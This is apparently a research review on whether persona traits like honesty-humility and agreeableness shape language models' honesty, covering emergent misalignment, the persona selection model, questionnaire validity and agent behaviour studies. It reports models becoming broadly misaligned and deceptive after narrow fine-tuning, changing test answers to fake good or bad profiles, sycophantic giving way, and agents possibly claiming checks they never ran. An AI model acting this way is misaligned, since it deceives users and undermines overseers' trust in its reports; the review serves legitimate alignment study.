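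The safest conclusion is that honesty-humility reduces selfish lies and probably most lies about plain facts, even those that benefit someone else. There is no good evidence that it reduces white lies about someone's work. A direct test would give the same people a chance to misreport a fact and a chance to soften an opinion, with the same listener and the same feelings at stake.

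## Theories of why a persona's traits might affect its honesty

People high in honesty-humility cheat less, but a sincere, modest persona wouldn't necessarily lie less, because a person's traits develop over many years, while a persona may be only a paragraph of instructions. There are three main explanations of how a persona's traits could still affect its honesty. On what might be called the character account, models learn from human text which traits go together, so a persona given one trait also takes on the others. On the wording account, the model just acts out the words in its instructions. On the single-dimension account, training leaves the model with one broad dimension from good to bad, and anything that moves it towards the bad end also makes it less honest.

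### Characters learned from human text

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of books, articles and forum posts. This is easier with some idea of who is speaking. If a character in a novel has repeatedly cheated his business partners, his promise to repay a loan is probably false, and a model that has learned this will predict the next page better. Over enough text, a model should learn many such links between traits.

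Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest recent statement of this view from an AI company in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic. They argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to several earlier writers. A shorter public version, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, gives the example of Claude promising Anthropic's staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A human character might well say this, but no developer would have a reason to train a model to say it.

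For a training example in which the model gives reply $y$ to input $x$, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would reply in that way, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. One can write this as Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

where $c$ is a type of character. One of their examples is about honesty. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential, and trains it to claim that it doesn't know what they are. The people who would say this are people willing to lie, so Marks and colleagues expect the training to produce a persona that is more willing to lie in general. Training it to say that it can't reveal them should avoid the problem.

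In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that the Dark Triad traits share a core of low agreeableness and low honesty-humility. They report that fine-tuning a model on as few as 36 questionnaire items changes its behaviour well beyond those items, and conclude that models contain "latent persona structures" that a small amount of fine-tuning can activate.

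There is evidence that these structures form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found internal directions for evil and sycophantic characters within the first 0.22% of a model's initial training. Adding those early directions to the finished chatbot still changed its behaviour, so later training can't have created them from nothing.

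The links between traits in models may not match those in people. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) changed models' traits by altering their activations rather than their prompts, then compared the effects on ability tests with those expected from human psychology. The direction matched in 14 of 19 comparisons, but all 14 matches appear to come from openness and conscientiousness. The study made no fixed prediction for agreeableness, and none of the comparisons involved honesty.

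The character account also has a gap that matters for honesty-humility, because psychologists measured what people did when they tossed a coin, while a model learns from what people write. Fiction contains plenty of characters like Dickens's Uriah Heep, who constantly calls himself humble while defrauding his employer. If such characters are common enough, an instruction to be "humble" could also make a persona somewhat hypocritical. Marks and colleagues add that the Assistant may draw on fictional AIs such as HAL 9000, for which there are no human data.

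### Acting out the wording

An operator who asks for an "agreeable" and "accommodating" tutor is asking for agreement. If the tutor then agrees with a student's false claim that Napoleon died in 1831, it may be following instructions, which would explain its answer without any link between traits.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* shows how hard this is to rule out. Its 275 personas range from "confrontational critics" to "accommodating mediators", and each description includes a communication style. In the test, a user states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. The paper's explanation, that models "inherit these tendencies" from agreeable people, is the character account, but an accommodating mediator would say yes on either account. The paper also measured agreeableness with only four facets (trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy), leaving out frankness and modesty, the parts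 of Big Five agreeableness most likely to work against sycophancy.

The best argument for the wording account is that a persona's effects seem to fade as tests move further from the prompt's wording. *Profile-LLM* (2025) found that simple prompts were enough to shift the questionnaire scores of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) also tested behaviour. Prompts for an agreeable persona strongly raised models' agreeableness scores (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but had almost no effect on how often the models switched sides on a moral dilemma when it was presented again with a user's opposing opinion (0.03, p = 0.67).

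If "agreeable" had activated a whole human-like character, that character should have given way to the user more often. Han and colleagues conclude that persona prompts change what models say about themselves and little else. The result also fits poorly with the wording account, because a model that took "agreeable" literally should have agreed with the user more often too. It fits best with the idea that models follow the wording only when the task closely resembles it, as a questionnaire about agreeableness does. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may apply an instruction to a wider range of tasks.

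### One dimension from good to bad

The main evidence for the single-dimension account is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology, while the original model gave none. It also became more willing to deceive. Betley and colleagues suggest that the same internal features may drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so strengthening them for one kind strengthens them for the rest.

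Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also found a feature inside GPT-4o that largely controls the effect. Turning the feature up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Rewarding a model for bad advice had a similar effect to fine-tuning it on examples. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than an example, so Wang and colleagues infer that general badness is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

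Other work suggests the same. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a recurring pattern in which one direction or feature accounts for the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which studies models trained to contradict their own beliefs, cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that training produces general badness because it is easier to learn than badness in one subject.

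The most direct test of whether there is only one dimension is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured the change in eight behaviours, including sycophancy, discrimination and deception (using questions from the MASK benchmark). To see how far the behaviours moved together, they computed an effective number of dimensions, which has the standard form

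$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, meaning the amount of variation along each independent direction. $D$ is 1 if all eight behaviours rise and fall together and 8 if they are unrelated. Domingues and colleagues got 1.63, with a single component covering 77.5% of the variation.

This probably overstates the case for a good-to-bad dimension. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average first, so most of the remaining variation is between models. Some models change a lot under any fine-tuning and others hardly change, which would make all eight behaviours rise together even if they had separate causes. Deception also fits the pattern worse than most other behaviours, and it dominates the second component. Honesty can apparently fall largely on its own. In Gemma 4 31B, deceptive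 answers rose by about 12 percentage points from an already high 70%, while no other behaviour rose by more than 7 points.

### How the character account explains emergent misalignment

Marks and colleagues attribute the link between insecure code and praise for Nazis to the kind of person who would produce both. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious, that malicious programmers plant a flaw in half of their programs, and that other programmers let one through in 1% of theirs. Seeing one flawed program then raises the probability that its author is malicious from 1% to about 34%. If the client had asked for a flawed program, both kinds of programmer would supply one, and the probability would stay at 1%.

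Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code did not produce similar broad misalignment when users in the training examples explicitly requested it, for instance for teaching. This is hard to explain if bad code by itself pushes a model towards badness. Wang and colleagues' results also fit the character account. Their feature is active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of their misaligned models.

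Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the persona structure involved in emergent misalignment exists before the harmful training. He identified directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's activations by comparing its activations when the same text came from a reckless speaker and from a cautious one. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason the misalignment didn't spread. Adding the directions to the model that had not been fine-tuned gives better evidence, because it raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

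The evidence about where these features come from is mixed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced them to web stories about villains and domination, as the character account would suggest. But fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on them did. Marks and colleagues could reply that only the question-and-answer pairs are evidence about the Assistant, because they present villainous answers in its own voice.

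Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject both explanations in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. A fine-tuned model's answers became less evil as questions got further from its training data, with distance measured in the original model's activations (an average rank correlation of −0.73). Distance had no such effect on models prompted to be evil. The directions produced by bad medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those produced by medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). These results are strong evidence against a single direction shared by all bad training. They also suggest that prompted and fine-tuned personas may need different explanations, so the wording account could be right only about prompted personas.

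The character and single-dimension accounts overlap. If human text mostly sorted characters into heroes and villains, a model trained on it would learn a single dimension. The two accounts differ mainly over mixed characters, such as a rude, stubborn person who never lies.

### What each account predicts

Two facets of HEXACO agreeableness should affect a tutor persona differently. Gentleness (reluctance to judge harshly) should inflate its feedback, such as by making it praise a dull essay, while flexibility (readiness to accommodate others) should make it give in when a student disputes the date of Napoleon's death. These hypotheses are based on the facets' definitions, because the human studies of kind feedback measured agreeableness as a whole. Some evidence suggests that sycophancy in models divides similarly. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, harmful training increased sycophancy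 on political questions (by 25% of the possible increase) but not the tendency to back down when a user asks "are you sure?" (0.5%, with a wide interval).

On the wording account, each facet affects only the behaviour its description mentions. On the character account, each facet should have some effect on both behaviours, because gentle people also tend to be flexible. This account also implies that self-serving lies should depend on honesty-humility, as they do in people. On the single-dimension account, a trait's effect depends on how good or bad it is overall. The predictions below assume that text reflects these patterns in people and that flexibility is roughly neutral.

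| Persona | Self-serving lies: character | Self-serving lies: wording | Self-serving lies: single dimension | Sycophancy: character | Sycophancy: wording | Sycophancy: single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low honesty-humility | More | More only if the description mentions cheating or lying | More | More, where flattery pays | More only if the description mentions flattery | More |
| High gentleness | Little change | No change | Fewer | Inflated feedback, some giving way | Inflated feedback only | Less |
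| High flexibility or compliance | Little change | No change | Little change | Gives way, some inflated feedback | Gives way only | Little change |
| Low agreeableness (HEXACO) | Little change | No change | More | Less | Less | More |

All three accounts can predict that a persona low in honesty-humility will lie more, so that trait is the least useful for telling them apart. Low agreeableness is much more useful. If a harsh, irritable persona lies more for its own benefit, that favours the single-dimension account, particularly if the persona also flatters more. The researcher would need to use the HEXACO version of agreeableness, because low Big Five agreeableness can include a lack of frankness, in which case the character account would also predict more lies.

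The accounts also differ on whether HEXACO agreeableness helps predict self-serving lies once honesty-humility is known. The character account implies that it adds almost nothing, as in humans. On the single-dimension account, both scores are imperfect measures of the same goodness, so a higher score on either should predict fewer lies even when the other is known.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

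To test the wording account, a researcher could describe a trait without using any word that means agreeing. She could write that the tutor forgave the friend who crashed her car and has never raised her voice at her children, instead of calling the tutor gentle or accommodating. She would also leave out any mention of feedback, arguments or honesty. If the tutor still marks essays more generously to the student's face than in private, or gives up correct dates more easily, that would be evidence against the wording account.

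A second comparison could distinguish the single-dimension account from the character account. One persona would be modest (she keeps her awards in a drawer) and another patient (she waits calmly in long queues), with readers rating both descriptions as equally likeable. The single-dimension account predicts that self-serving lies will fall by about the same amount for both. The character account predicts a larger fall for the modest persona, because modest people tend to cheat less, while HEXACO agreeableness, which includes patience, has little relation to cheating. The wording account predicts no change for either persona.

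The wording account becomes a version of the character account if its defenders argue that "forgave" and "never raised her voice" still suggest giving in because the phrases appear in similar contexts. A model could only have learned that association from human text.

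## Questionnaire studies of models

To find out whether modest personas lie less, a researcher first needs to measure how modest a persona is. The easiest way is to give the model a questionnaire written for people, such as the HEXACO-60, which has ten items for each of six dimensions. A model will nearly always produce answers that can be scored, but the score is useful only if the answers correlate with each other the way people's do, or at least predict how the model behaves. Early studies mostly found that models' answers didn't correlate the way people's do, although answers from simulated groups of people have come closer. The evidence that scores predict behaviour is weaker. In the most comprehensive test, the relationship between trait scores and behaviour matched the human direction about as often as expected by chance, and that test didn't include honesty-humility.

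### How to tell whether a questionnaire fits

In the factor analysis that produced the Big Five and HEXACO, researchers had no fixed idea of which items belonged together. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first predicts which items measure which trait, for example that ten particular items measure only honesty-humility. This sets those items' loadings on every other factor to zero. Software then looks for the remaining loadings that bring the predicted correlations as close as possible to the observed ones.

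The last step is to measure the remaining gap between the predicted and observed correlations. One measure, the SRMR, is roughly the typical size of that gap, so a value of 0.08 means the predictions are typically off by about 0.08. Another, the CFI, measures how much better the predictions are than assuming that no items are related, with 1 as a perfect score. If the proposed structure is badly wrong, the software may find no solution or return an impossible one, such as a correlation above 1.

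A bad fit can have a simple cause. The HEXACO-60 has one item about refusing to flatter anyone for a promotion and another about laughing at someone's worst jokes to get something from them. Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with the second item indicates low sincerity, so researchers reverse its score by subtracting the answer from 6. The table shows invented answers.

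| Respondent | Refuses to flatter | Laughs at bad jokes | Second item, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere person | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Insincere person | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Model with persona A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Model with persona B | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two people's scores on the first item and the reversed second item rise together. The model agrees with both statements under both personas, but more strongly as persona B, so B scores higher than A on the first item and lower on the reversed second item. A single sincerity factor can't fit this pattern. Averaging the two scores hides it, because both personas average 3, which looks like middling sincerity.

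Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that real models do this, and named it agree bias. For a respondent $i$, it is

$$a_i = \bar s_i^{\,\text{normal}} - \bar s_i^{\,\text{reversed}}$$

where the first term is the average score on normally worded items and the second is the average on reversed items, after the reversal. Persona A has an agree bias of 4 − 2 = 2, and someone who answers consistently has one of about zero. On a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, the average for just over a million people was close to zero. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Few people agree as indiscriminately as the latter two models did (p < 0.005), but GPT-4 was less unusual, since about one person in nine had at least as much agree bias.

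Agree bias is one way in which a questionnaire can fail to be measurement invariant. This requirement says that two respondents with the same level of a trait should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they belong to:

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

Here $x$ is the set of answers, $w$ the level of the trait, $v$ the group (people or models), and $F$ the distribution of answers. Researchers test this by fitting the same confirmatory factor analysis to both groups and checking whether the loadings match. If they don't, a modesty score of 4 from a model doesn't mean the same thing as a 4 from a person. The model's score might still predict its behaviour for some other reason, but that would need separate evidence.

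### The early dispute

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reported the most optimistic early result in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. To get enough variation, they combined 50 short biographies (containing lines such as "I like to remodel homes") and different wordings of the instructions into 1,250 versions of each test. Each model took two Big Five questionnaires (of 300 and 44 items) and 11 related psychological tests.

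Serapio-García and colleagues accepted a trait score as valid only if it passed several checks. The items within a scale had to agree with one another. The two questionnaires had to correlate more strongly for the same trait than for different traits, by an average of at least 0.40. The scores also had to relate to the other 11 tests at least as strongly as they do in people. Some models passed, and larger models and those fine-tuned to follow instructions did better. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

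These checks are serious, and the 0.40 margin guards against a model that gives flattering answers to everything. But most of the checks use total scores, which can look normal when individual items do not, and the factor structure of the items was only a side analysis.

Sühr and colleagues looked at the items of the Big Five Inventory-2, using 100 completed copies from each of three models in each of several set-ups, most of which assigned the model different personas. In human data, the items form five clear blocks, with reversed items at the opposite end of the same block. None of the models produced the five blocks, and only GPT-4 partly separated the normal items from the reversed ones.

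Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) reached more sceptical conclusions in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 either 150 biographies of the kind described above or 1,000 profiles of real people who had taken part in a BBC survey. The profiles consisted mostly of facts such as age, education and occupation. With the biographies, the item loadings in GPT-4's answers were comparable to people's for every trait except neuroticism, but the five traits correlated with each other much more strongly than they do in people. With the real profiles, the software could not fit the Big Five model to GPT-4's answers.

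Their results also show how a fit statistic can mislead. GPT-3.5 with the real profiles had an RMSEA (another measure of misfit) of 0.06, the same as the human data, but most of its loadings were below 0.5. When items barely correlate with one another, even a useless model of their structure makes only small errors, because there is little correlation to predict.

### What happened to honesty-humility

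These studies used the Big Five, which doesn't measure honesty-humility. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) used the HEXACO-60, which does, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, a 42-item questionnaire about psychopathy, entitlement and cruelty. It compared answers from 365 people in the UK with about 400 sets of answers from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

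The six-dimension structure fitted the human answers only moderately well (an SRMR of 0.08 and a CFI of 0.75). The software returned correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and found no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out any factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues then ran an exploratory analysis, with no structure specified in advance. The first factor in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reversed items from different dimensions, as one would expect if the models were agreeing with statements regardless of content. However, a few honesty-humility items formed a separate factor in GPT-4.

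The table gives the correlations between honesty-humility and each part of the dark scale. They are negative in people, as expected.

| Dark dimension | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 | No variation |
| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

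When GPT-3.5 gave more honest and humble answers, it also tended to give more cruel and entitled ones. The four correlations are almost identical, so they probably reflect one quirk in how the model filled in the scales. GPT-4's correlations have the same sign as those in humans, and Peereboom and colleagues point out that anyone who looked only at these would wrongly conclude that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4.

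However, this study is a weak test of whether personas differ in human-like ways, because Peereboom and colleagues didn't assign any personas. Each model's answers differed only because of random sampling and changes in temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. This is a bit like giving one person the same questionnaire 400 times, whereas the tutoring company needs results from many different personas, some modest and some arrogant.

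### Simulated people and other formats

*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) repeated the adjective study behind HEXACO with generative agents, which are characters played by a language model in place of human participants. The analysis gave ten factors, eight of which matched HEXACO. Honesty-humility, agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness each had one factor, while emotionality was split into three.

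This is better evidence than the earlier studies offer that honesty-humility can emerge as a separate dimension in model output. But the match is looser than it sounds, because it is based on whether the leading adjectives in each factor had similar meanings to those in the human study. Measures of similarity in meaning tend to treat opposites such as "gentle" and "abrasive" as related, since people use them in similar contexts, so they can miss an adjective that is at the wrong end of a factor. "Forbearing", which means patient, was probably at the wrong end, because it had a loading of 0.67 on the disagreeableness factor, alongside "sharp-tongued" (0.74) and "abrasive" (0.69). The agents may just have misread a rare word.

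A simulated population mainly shows what a model has learned about how traits combine in people. The character account assumes that models have learned one such pattern, that sincere people tend to be modest. But a simulated population doesn't show that the model's default persona has these traits, or that a character who claims to be sincere will act sincerely.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Lin (2027) suggests that rating scales may be part of the problem. Lin describes a study by Ye and colleagues that scored models' values from free text and largely recovered the circular arrangement in which psychologists place human values. Lin also discusses TRAIT, a test in which models choose between actions in concrete situations. High agreeableness went with low Dark Triad scores on this test, as it does in people. So a model whose ratings look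 incoherent may still have some structure that can be detected with a different format.

Consistent answers may reflect familiar wording, because items from well-known questionnaires appear word for word in the text that models learn from. Peereboom and colleagues partly guarded against this by using a dark-trait scale published after the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. On that scale, the models' answers had too little in common to justify a factor analysis. Lin also cites evidence that a model's apparent personality can change when the answer options are labeled with letters instead of numbers.

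Lin also warns that developers often train models on human ratings of their replies, which can reward agreeable and respectable answers. If a model then endorses almost every desirable statement, its traits will all seem to rise and fall together. This looks like a single dimension from good to bad, but it might reflect only how the model answers questionnaires, not how it behaves elsewhere. Strong correlations between questionnaire traits, such as those in GPT-4's answers, are therefore poor evidence for the single-dimension account.

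### Answers that change with the situation

People sometimes distort their answers to a personality test, such as when applying for a job. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do the same with the Dark Triad. Seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, took TRAIT. Each trait had about 1,000 situations, and each situation had four possible responses, two typical of high scorers and two typical of low scorers. A model's score for a trait was the percentage of situations in which it chose a response typical of high scorers.

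In the baseline condition, the prompt told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts described a situation without saying how to answer. Two situations gave a reason to look good: a job application at a psychological treatment centre, and a court review that could lead to looser custody. The other two gave a reason to look bad: an application for a leadership job that involved harming employees' interests, and an assessment after a serious incident, where signs of impairment might lead to treatment instead of prison.

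Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores when they had a reason to look good, and raised them for the leadership job. The changes were generally smaller in the court situations. Psychopathy scores moved less consistently, and several models had little room to lower them because they had started near zero. When Popa and colleagues then told the models outright to project a ruthless profile for the leadership job, most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. GPT-4.1 was partly an exception because 37% to 61% of its answers were missing or filtered in the worst-affected cases, though the answers it did give shifted strongly.

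It isn't clear that this is faking in the human sense. A person who fakes knows what they are like and reports something else, but nobody has established what these models are like, and the "private" baseline is just another prompt. A description of a ruthless job may also lead a model to adopt a ruthless persona and then describe that persona accurately. To distinguish this from faking, researchers would have to check whether the model also became more ruthless in tasks unrelated to the assessment.

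Either way, the tutoring company shouldn't use a questionnaire to screen its tutors. A persona that lies when it benefits from lying has a reason to claim to be sincere if it can tell the company is choosing between candidates. The experiments that linked honesty-humility to cheating in people mostly avoided this problem because their participants had little to gain from looking honest. TRAIT's use of concrete situations may produce a more human-like structure than rating scales do, but the answers can still change with the stakes.

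### Whether the answers predict behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* comes closest to testing whether questionnaire answers predict honesty. Han and colleagues first compared six small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, meaning self-control and persistence towards goals. After training, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers became steadier for most traits, and their self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as in people.

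Han and colleagues then compared the trait scores of 12 trained models with their behaviour. Six were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and six were large, including Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models completed a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-matching test for stereotypes, two honesty tasks and a sycophancy task.

In the first honesty task, the model gave a one-word answer to a factual question and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Half of the questions included made-up names. The model was overconfident if its confidence exceeded its accuracy. In the second task, it saw its answer again and rated its confidence again, and a large difference between the two ratings counted as inconsistency. Neither task measures lying as Ren and colleagues define it, because an overconfident model may believe its wrong answer, and a model could lie while reporting the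 same confidence both times.

In the sycophancy task described earlier, a user disagreed with the model's answer to a moral dilemma. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so a model that switched answers might have been deferring to the user or might have judged the options nearly equal.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among all links, significant or not, the share in the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, and only Qwen3 235B was clearly better than chance.

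The results for agreeableness differed by model size, which these averages do not show. In the table below, each coefficient shows how a task score changed with self-reported agreeableness, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05. Coefficients can be compared only within a row, because the tasks use different scales.

| Behaviour | Direction expected from people | All 12 models | Six small models | Six large models |
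|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to the user's view | More | 0.91 | −10.46* | 6.61* |
| Overconfidence | Less | −0.75 | 2.88 | −2.18* |
| Inconsistent confidence | Less | −3.48* | 1.18 | −7.62* |
| Risk-taking | Less | −0.96 | −0.13 | −2.15 |
| Stereotyping | Less | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

In the large models, higher agreeableness went with more switching to the user's view, less overconfidence and more consistent confidence, all in the same direction as in humans. In the small models, it went with less switching. The coefficient for all 12 models is small (0.91) because these opposite effects partly cancel out. Han and colleagues conclude overall that self-reports rarely carry over into behaviour. At least for agreeableness, that conclusion therefore fits the small models better than the large ones.

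Still, six models is a very small sample, even if each answered many times. Lin warns that treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people makes results look more certain than they are. The large models also differ in developer and training, so something other than agreeableness could explain the pattern. Han and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length before answering.

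The study says even less about honesty-humility, which it didn't measure. Han and colleagues mention HEXACO only as something future work could use.

### What an assigned persona changed

Han and colleagues also assigned personas, which comes closer to testing causation. One prompt was "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They used three styles of prompt, each with three sets of adjectives, and tested how well a model's scores predicted whether it had been given the persona. Results varied somewhat by prompt style around the averages given earlier. The coefficients ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for switching to the user's view, and only some of those for switching were significant. Even the largest effect on behaviour was far smaller than the effect on self-description.

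The choice of adjectives may explain part of this. Apart from "agreeable" itself, they were "supportive", "compassionate", "cooperative" and "empathetic", which mostly describe kindness. The task measures giving way in a disagreement, which HEXACO classes as flexibility. Kindness can work against giving way. Lin describes a simulation of Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give another person electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than models with no assigned personality.

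A second persona, described with words such as "disciplined" and "goal-oriented", was meant to raise self-regulation. It had an even stronger effect on conscientiousness, and it lowered agreeableness and openness, although both traits had been associated with higher self-regulation when the models had no special persona. All the traits were in one regression, so the decreases may partly mean that agreeableness and openness were lower than expected for such a conscientious character. This is another sign that the factor structure depends on where the variation comes from, since traits that rise together across ordinary answers can separate when an operator asks for one of them.

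Better measurement might reveal stronger links with behaviour. A noisy questionnaire can't predict anything well, because its correlation with another measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If its reliability is 0.40, the highest possible correlation is about 0.63. Lin cites one test that avoided self-description by measuring how positively or negatively models responded to 5,000 neutral words. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models then wrote. Questionnaires usually predict behaviour much less well, but this test was predicting something similar to what it measured, since both were about emotional tone. Predicting lies from signs of modesty in a model's ordinary writing would be harder, and much more useful to the tutoring company.

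## Observed behaviour of models

Researchers can record what models do, rather than ask models to describe themselves, and look for behaviours that are correlated. Studies of this kind have found dimensions such as planning and politeness, but none for honesty. The studies didn't measure lying, so they provide little evidence about whether models differ in honesty.

### Six dimensions from recorded work

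The largest of these studies is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 recorded runs from 21 public benchmarks, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and usually its instructions). They discarded unsuitable runs and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness, which left 27,803.

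Each run was described with 318 features. Of these, 211 capture patterns in the agent's actions, such as how often planning follows evaluation. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each step with an action such as planning or reasoning. The other 107 features come from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as politeness and certainty.

Some tasks and harnesses would make any model wordier, so Zhao and colleagues split each feature's value in run $i$ into parts:

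$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, $\alpha$ is the effect of the task, $\beta$ the effect of the harness, $\gamma$ the effect of the model, and $e$ everything else. They subtracted the task and harness effects, then applied three tests:

- **Stability.** They split each model's runs on a task into random halves and required the halves to agree (a reliability of at least 0.7). This left 179 features.
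- **Consistency across tasks.** Models that scored high on a feature in one kind of task had to score high in others (an average correlation of at least 0.3). This left 118.
- **Difference between models.** At least 10% of the remaining variance had to lie between models. This left 79.

Factor analysis of the 31 surviving action features gave two factors, and a separate analysis of the 48 wording features gave four.

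| Factor | What high scorers do | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | State their next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyse each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Write full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, MiniMax M2.1 |
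| Responsible | Use "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrate their own checking with enthusiasm | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Use "not", "never" and "always" a lot | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | No clear group |

Most of these factors barely changed when Zhao and colleagues left out one kind of task at a time, though "absolutist" disappeared without the dialogue tasks. The labelling of actions is a bigger worry, because on 56 steps labelled by both GPT-OSS-120B and a person, agreement beyond chance was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect. "Planful" and "deliberate" may therefore partly reflect how GPT-OSS-120B labels actions, a problem that doesn't affect the four wording factors.

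The factors correlated only weakly with the models' descriptions of themselves on a Big Five questionnaire (mean absolute correlation 0.11). "Responsible" is the closest match to agreeableness, but its correlation with self-reported agreeableness was −0.20, which is opposite to the expected direction and small enough to be due to chance.

### Whether lying could have shown up

The "responsible" factor measures polite, collaborative wording, not whether an agent admits its mistakes. Its highest loadings are for "clout" (0.92), which is LIWC's score for confident, high-status language, references to other people (0.87) and politeness (0.83). "We" also loads positively (0.79), while "I" (−0.62) and words of certainty (−0.61) load negatively. An agent that wrote "We have now checked all your citations, thank you for your patience" would score high whether or not it had opened any of them.

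The only feature that sounds like honesty is LIWC's "authentic" score. Its loading on the "responsible" factor was −0.37, just short of the 0.40 in magnitude that Zhao and colleagues required to include a feature in a factor. LIWC calculates this score from word choice alone, so it can't be used to distinguish true reports from false ones. The action features can't either, because GPT-OSS-120B labelled short quotes from each step and could have labelled a false claim of having checked something as "evaluation".

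Even a good measure of lying would not have produced an honesty factor on its own, because a factor needs several related features. The measure might also have failed the consistency test if models lied only in tasks that gave them a reason to.

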